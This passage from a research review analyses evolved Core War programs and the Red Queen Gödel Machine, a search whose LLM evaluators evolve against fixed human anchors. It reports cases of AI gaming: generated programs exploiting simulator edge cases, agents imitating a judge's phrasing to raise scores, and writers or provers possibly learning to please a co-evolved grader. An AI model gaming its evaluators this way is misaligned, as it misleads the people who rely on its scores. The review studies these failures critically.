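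The paper also varies the history length K, the number of recent champions that a new warrior faces. With K = 1, it faces only the latest champion, as in the simplest kind of self-play. The full method uses K = 10. The runs seem to have lasted 20 rounds, since the paper reports 1,920 grids for 96 runs. If so, even the full method would eventually have dropped its earliest champions.

### Scores against human-written warriors

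In a first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 search steps per target. A warrior that the model wrote without search beat only 1.7 per cent of the human warriors on average. After the search, 89.1 per cent of the human warriors lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3 per cent lost to or tied with at least one. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of them on average.

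These figures measure average strength separately from exploitability. For nearly every human-written warrior, a search that uses little compute can find a program that beats it, but that program usually loses to most other warriors.

The main experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human warrior. Kumar and colleagues measured each champion's generality as the share of 317 human warriors that it beat or tied in one-on-one matches. Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length, including K = 1. One warrior they chose as an example beat 80.1 per cent of the human warriors and beat or tied 84.5 per cent.

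This is better evidence of global progress than a tournament among champions from the same algorithm, because people wrote the test opponents and a run could have met at most one of them, its own starting warrior. The human warriors come from public code repositories, so the language model may have seen some of them in training, though its poor first attempts suggest that it learned little from them.

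The comparison with the single-round specialists is harder to interpret. In the main experiment, each round's search began with the previous champions in its grid, including the human-written w₀, while the single-round searches had no human code to build on. Some of the higher generality may therefore come from the starting material rather than from facing several opponents in turn. This difference doesn't affect the rise within the 96 runs.

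### Convergence and cycles

The 96 runs also became more alike. Kumar and colleagues describe each warrior's behaviour, or "phenotype", as the list of its scores against the 317 human warriors. The variance of these lists across runs fell over the rounds, and within each run the lists changed less and less from one champion to the next. The researchers had partly expected the changes within runs to shrink, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents, but they had not expected independent runs to converge.

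The programs' source code did not become more alike. A text-embedding model turned each program into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and the variance of these lists stayed about the same. The paper compares this to convergent evolution, in which different species evolve similar traits through different genes.

The convergence is weak. It appears only in statistics over many runs, and if the fitted trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The measure also can't show that the warriors were settling on one strategy. If two warriors beat nearly all of the 317 opponents, their lists of scores must be similar, even if one wins by scattering DATs and the other by copying itself. Some of the measured convergence could therefore reflect the warriors' rising generality.

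Kumar and colleagues found cycles, groups of three champions that beat each other in a circle. Over all the runs, the full method produced 77 per cent fewer cycles than K = 1. This agrees with earlier results on archives of past opponents, but nearly a quarter of the cycles remained. The count covers only which champions beat which, so it doesn't show whether a run returned to strategies it had abandoned.

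Measuring generality takes 317 sets of simulations per warrior, so the researchers tried to predict it from an embedding of the warrior's source code alone. A linear model explained up to 46 per cent of the variance on warriors it had not been fitted to. They suggest using such predictors to filter candidates or even replace simulations during the search. That would change the test, because the search would favour any program the predictor overrated.

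### When the evaluator has to improve too

In Core War, the simulator decides which program wins. Even there, Kumar and colleagues had to modify the simulator because generated programs exploited its edge cases, for example with numbers that grew extremely large. Essays, proofs and research papers have no simulator, so a search for better ones needs another way to judge them.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, June 2026; third version 8 October) uses language models as judges and lets the judges evolve. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Practical successors to that machine, such as the Darwin and Huxley–Gödel machines, edit their own code and test the results on a fixed benchmark instead of looking for proofs. Once every candidate passes the benchmark, its scores no longer show which candidate is best.

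The units that evolve are workspaces. A workspace contains one or more task agents, such as a coder, an evaluator, such as a code reviewer, and a meta-agent that edits the workspace, including its own code. All of them call a language model that does not change. Evolution changes their instructions, tools and surrounding code. The search runs as follows:

1. After N evaluations, if there are no more than about N^0.6 workspaces, choose a parent and have its meta-agent produce an edited copy. This gives about 63 workspaces after 1,000 evaluations.
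2. Otherwise choose a workspace, test it on the role and task that it has been tested on least, and record success or failure.
3. At certain checkpoints, consider replacing the evaluators.
4. When the budget runs out, return the workspace with the highest "best belief".

The search chooses a parent workspace by the combined success rate of the workspace and all its descendants, because an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. It usually chooses workspaces with high rates but sometimes chooses others.

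The best belief is a cautious estimate of an agent's success rate. With S successes and F failures, it is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. An agent with 9 successes in 10 tests gets about 0.64, and one with 80 in 100 gets about 0.73, so the second ranks higher despite its lower raw rate.

### Fixed epochs and outside anchors

The time between two checkpoints is an epoch. Within an epoch, the evaluator that scores the task agents stays frozen, as do the existing workspaces and the scoring rule. Meanwhile, new workspaces contain new versions of the evaluator. The search tests these challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with answers from outside the system. The anchors are:

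- for paper reviewing, recorded decisions to accept or reject human-written papers
- for proof grading, human grades for solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad
- for code review, accepted and rejected changes to software, or patches that had passed or failed a benchmark's tests.

At a checkpoint, the evaluator with the highest best belief on the anchor takes over, unless it only ties with the current one. The search then erases every record that depended on the replaced evaluator. For example, a coder with 30 results from executable tests and 40 verdicts from that evaluator keeps only the 30 test results.

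In a control run without erasure, the ranking of the workspaces hardly changed when a new evaluator took over, because the old verdicts outweighed the new ones (correlations were 0.90 or more before and after). This shows that erasure lets a new evaluator affect the search, but the ablation doesn't show that erasure produced better evaluators. Reviewers reached 95.0 per cent accuracy on the anchor with erasure and 92.9 per cent without it, each with a margin of error of about 10 points.

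Erasing records means the search has to score old work again, so checkpoints come only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. With a budget of 12,288 evaluations, the search has to reprocess at most 24,576 records. Reassessing everything after each evaluation could require reprocessing about 75 million.

### What the freeze guarantees

Iacob and colleagues prove that each epoch is an ordinary search with a fixed objective, assuming that a given workspace's probability of succeeding at a given task doesn't change during the epoch. Freezing the evaluator is meant to ensure this, but they acknowledge that the assumption could fail if an outside company updates the language model mid-run.

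A theorem about the Huxley–Gödel machine then applies within the epoch. It states that a search can do what a Gödel machine does within its budget if it has an oracle for the true value of each workspace's line of descendants. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's quality matters and that consulting the oracle uses none of the budget. A real search has only estimates from a limited number of tests, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find a better agent.

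The guarantee for evaluators is more concrete. Let Q(e) be evaluator e's accuracy on the anchor. If the search compares all candidates on the whole anchor, Q rises at every replacement, and an anchor of 100 equally weighted examples allows at most 100 replacements. If the scores used for the comparison may be off by up to η, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta$$

This guarantee is weak for small samples. After 100 tests, the paper's general bound allows the best belief to differ from the average estimate by up to 0.22, which alone would allow Q to fall by 0.44. The actual difference is usually smaller. For example, it is about 0.07 for 80 successes in 100 tests.

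Like the success-story algorithm, which Iacob and colleagues cite as one of their forerunners, this rule determines whether to accept changes that a system makes to itself. But it compares old and new evaluators on the same examples, while the success-story algorithm compares rewards from different times.

The evaluators' environment is stationary because the anchor stays the same whatever the coders and writers do. Only the task agents have to adapt to something that changes, so this basic form of the system has little of the mutual adaptation that defines Red Queen dynamics. The task agents also have no guarantee from one epoch to the next, because their objective changes with the evaluator.

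The two sides do affect each other in an optional extension, which the researchers used for papers and for one of the coding benchmarks. After a replacement, the outputs that the old evaluator had accepted form an "adversarial pool", and later evaluators gain credit for rejecting them. An evaluator's score becomes

$$Q_P=\tfrac12 p_+ +\tfrac14 p_- +\tfrac14 r_P$$

where p₊ and p₋ are its accuracies on the good and bad examples in the anchor and r_P is the share of the pool that it rejects. When the pool changes, so does the score of every evaluator, but by no more than 0.25, since the pool has only a quarter of the weight.

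### Results with an outside test

The main baseline, HGM-H, uses the same kind of search with frozen evaluators. The table lists each system's best result on examples that the search had not used.

| Task | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Frozen evaluators | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, DeepSWE (28 tasks) | 82.1% passed | 75.0% passed | Executable tests |
| Coding, Polyglot (166 tasks) | 71.7% passed | 69.9% passed | Executable tests |
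| Robot jumping (30 trials each) | 0.365 m | 0.306 m | Physics simulation |
| Reviewing papers (100 papers) | 84% correct | 88% correct | Recorded decisions |
| Writing papers (100 papers) | 40.5% accepted | 21.8% accepted | Four AI reviewers |
| Writing proofs (20 problems) | 4.33 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 | Three AI graders |

The largest gain by far was in paper writing, where only AI reviewers judged the result. But in paper reviewing, which has an outside standard, the search with frozen evaluators did better.

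DeepSWE consists of long software-engineering tasks. Both searches used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with low reasoning effort for the coders. The scores of 82.1 and 75.0 per cent differ by only two tasks, 23 against 21, and there was one search of each kind. Even if the higher-scoring coder passed every task the other did and two more, it would win both of those by chance one time in four. Both coders did better than GPT-6 Astra in a standard coding program at the same low effort, which passed 68.8 per cent, but neither matched the 83.0 per cent it passed at high effort.

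Iacob and colleagues attribute the gain to the evolving code reviewer, which judged every patch the coders wrote, but their appendix makes this doubtful. The reviewer changed 11 times, and the winning coder appeared after the third change. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 per cent of the patches that failed the tests, and its acceptance rate for patches that passed was higher or only slightly lower. They concede that such reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The last reviewer was better at telling the two apart, accepting 21 per cent of failing patches and 35 per cent of passing ones, but it appeared after the winning coder and so could not have helped the search find it.

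The extra role may also have helped because work on the reviewer improved the coder as a by-product. In this run, 83 per cent of the accepted edits that changed code altered code that the coder and reviewer shared or code for both roles. The result could instead be due to luck. Running both searches several times, and adding a version in which the reviewer gives random verdicts, would help to separate these explanations.

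On Polyglot, a set of shorter programming exercises, the gap is three tasks out of 166. The more interesting claim is that the evolving search reached its result with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. This comparison also comes from one run of each kind.

Of these comparisons, only the robot experiment included repeated searches, five of each kind. Agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The Red Queen version changed the tasks instead of the evaluator, placing increasingly large obstacles in the robot's path. The researchers then asked the agents for reward functions that would make the robot jump, a task they had not practised. All five searches with obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of the five without.

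### Papers and proofs that only models judged

The paper writers received the titles and abstracts of existing papers and wrote the rest. Each writer produced 100 papers, which four AI reviewers accepted or rejected.

| Reviewer | Frozen-evaluator writer | Red Queen writer, similar cost | Red Queen writer, best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana prompt | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| DGM-H | 12% | 43% | 40% |
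| HGM-H | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen, adversarial | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The averages give the reported ratios of 1.78 and 1.86. The last reviewer came from the same run as the Red Queen writers, but leaving it out lowers the ratios only to about 1.64 and 1.70, so the advantage doesn't come only from a reviewer favouring the writers it evolved with.

The reviewers' acceptance rates for the same 100 papers ranged from 5 to 86 per cent, so it is hard to say what they were measuring. The writers and all four reviewers used the same language model, GPT-5.5, so they may share blind spots, much as KataGo's networks did in self-play. A writer that learns to sound careful could get its papers accepted by all four. No human judged the papers, and a text written from a title and an abstract can report convincing experiments that nobody ran.

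For proofs, each system wrote solutions to 20 Olympiad problems, and three AI graders marked them out of 7. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, compared with 3.73 for the baseline and 4.07 for IMO25, a hand-designed pipeline. The stated standard errors, about 0.4, treat the 60 marks as independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the three graders marked the same 20 proofs.

One of the three graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without it, the prover's average falls to 4.03, slightly below IMO25's 4.08 but still above the baseline's 3.60. The marks for complete proofs show the same thing more clearly:

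| Grader | IMO25: proofs with full marks | Best Red Queen prover: proofs with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| ProofAutoGrader | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| HGM-H | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Red Queen | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The Red Queen grader scored IMO25 no higher than the other graders did, but it gave full marks to three or four more proofs by the prover from its own run than they did. During the search, a proof counted as a success only if the current grader gave it full marks, so the prover may have learned to write proofs that this kind of grader scores highly. The extra full marks may also be correct, since the grader had learned from human grades to give credit for unusual or terse solutions, and it matched human grades better than the other graders did. Human grades for these 20 proofs would show whether the extra full marks were deserved.

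### A better agent or a more lenient evaluator

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from one epoch to the next. Let A(w, e) be the rate at which evaluator e accepts the work of writer w. As with pursuers and evaders, the change has two parts:

$$A(w_2,e_2)-A(w_1,e_1)=\big[A(w_2,e_1)-A(w_1,e_1)\big]+\big[A(w_2,e_2)-A(w_2,e_1)\big]$$

The second bracket is the effect of changing the evaluator. Freezing the evaluator makes this effect zero within an epoch, and erasing old records prevents mixing verdicts from different evaluators. A rise within an epoch therefore can't come from a more lenient evaluator, but it can still come from a writer that has found the frozen evaluator's mistakes.

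An experiment with a smaller model suggests how this can happen. A reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, compared with an acceptance rate of 90 per cent under the full method. But the unchanging reviewer was right on only 78 per cent of the anchor, compared with 95 per cent for the full method's reviewer.

The anchor limits leniency between epochs, because an evaluator that accepts everything is right on only half of a balanced set. Even so, on DeepSWE, reviewers that accepted nearly everything remained in use for most of the changes because no challenger had scored higher on the anchor. A good score on the anchor may not carry over to judging the agents' own work. The baseline's paper reviewer judged 88 per cent of human-written papers correctly, yet it accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones.

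The adversarial pool was meant to correct this bias. The reviewer it produced accepts 32 per cent of human papers and 29 to 31 per cent of the Red Queen writers' papers. It is 80 per cent accurate on human papers, compared with 84 per cent for the reviewer it replaced. Iacob and colleagues call it equally stringent on both kinds of paper, but equal acceptance rates mean equal standards only if the papers are equally good. If the AI papers are worse, this reviewer is still too lenient on them. The pool also counts everything the old reviewer accepted as a mistake, so it would penalise a new reviewer for accepting a good AI-written paper.

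In an online explanation of the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues say that the anchor keeps the evaluation from drifting but also limits it to what the anchor can measure. They hope to overcome this limit by adding objectives and keeping the anchor only as a guardrail. In their first example, the adversarial reviewer, the extra objective somewhat reduced accuracy on the anchor.

### Other systems and outside checks

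A judge's agreement with people on a small sample can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge tuned to match human labels on 15 examples agreed with them 80 per cent of the time, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54. Some of the agents also raised their scores by imitating the judge's phrasing without changing anything of substance. Iacob and colleagues guard against misleading agreement by testing their reviewers and graders on examples not used in the search. Their protection against imitation is weaker because it depends on the panels.

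The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends judging the final results with a different judge than the one that guided the search, such as a more capable model or a different set of criteria. The Red Queen panels only partly meet this recommendation, because most of their members came from outside the run but one member of each panel came from within it.

Most comparable systems also keep an outside standard. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes several systems that let the evaluator change, and notes that something external still validates the improved evaluator in each. In one of them, agents evolve their own benchmark, but the verifier remains Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *VeriEvolve*'s own method generates evaluators from a task's instructions and starting state, then revises them using the agents' results.

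No one seems to have independently replicated the Red Queen Gödel Machine yet. *Verify by Doing* (November 2026) uses an adapted version as a baseline, but that version replaces the labelled anchors with observations made during the task, so its results can't confirm or refute claims that depend on the anchors. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a news article about the June version, calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far the approach can scale.
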